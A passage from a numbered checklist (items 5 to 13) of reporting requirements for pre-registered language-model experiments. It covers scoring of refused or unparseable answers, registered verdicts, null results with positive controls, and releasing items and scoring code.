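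5. The number of refused, truncated and unparseable answers in each condition, and how the researchers scored them.
6. The registered outcome on all items, before any result for selected items.
7. For an analysis of correct answers only, the number of items left in each condition and the result on the items they share.
8. The number of registered tests and the number used in the correction for multiple testing.
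9. The registered verdict in its original wording, even if it is "insufficient data".
10. For a null result, the model's base accuracy, the result of the positive control, and the largest effect that the interval leaves open.
11. A clear label on every exploratory analysis.
12. The exact models, prompts and level of difficulty to which the conclusion applies.
13. The items, raw responses and scoring code, so that others can rescore the answers.
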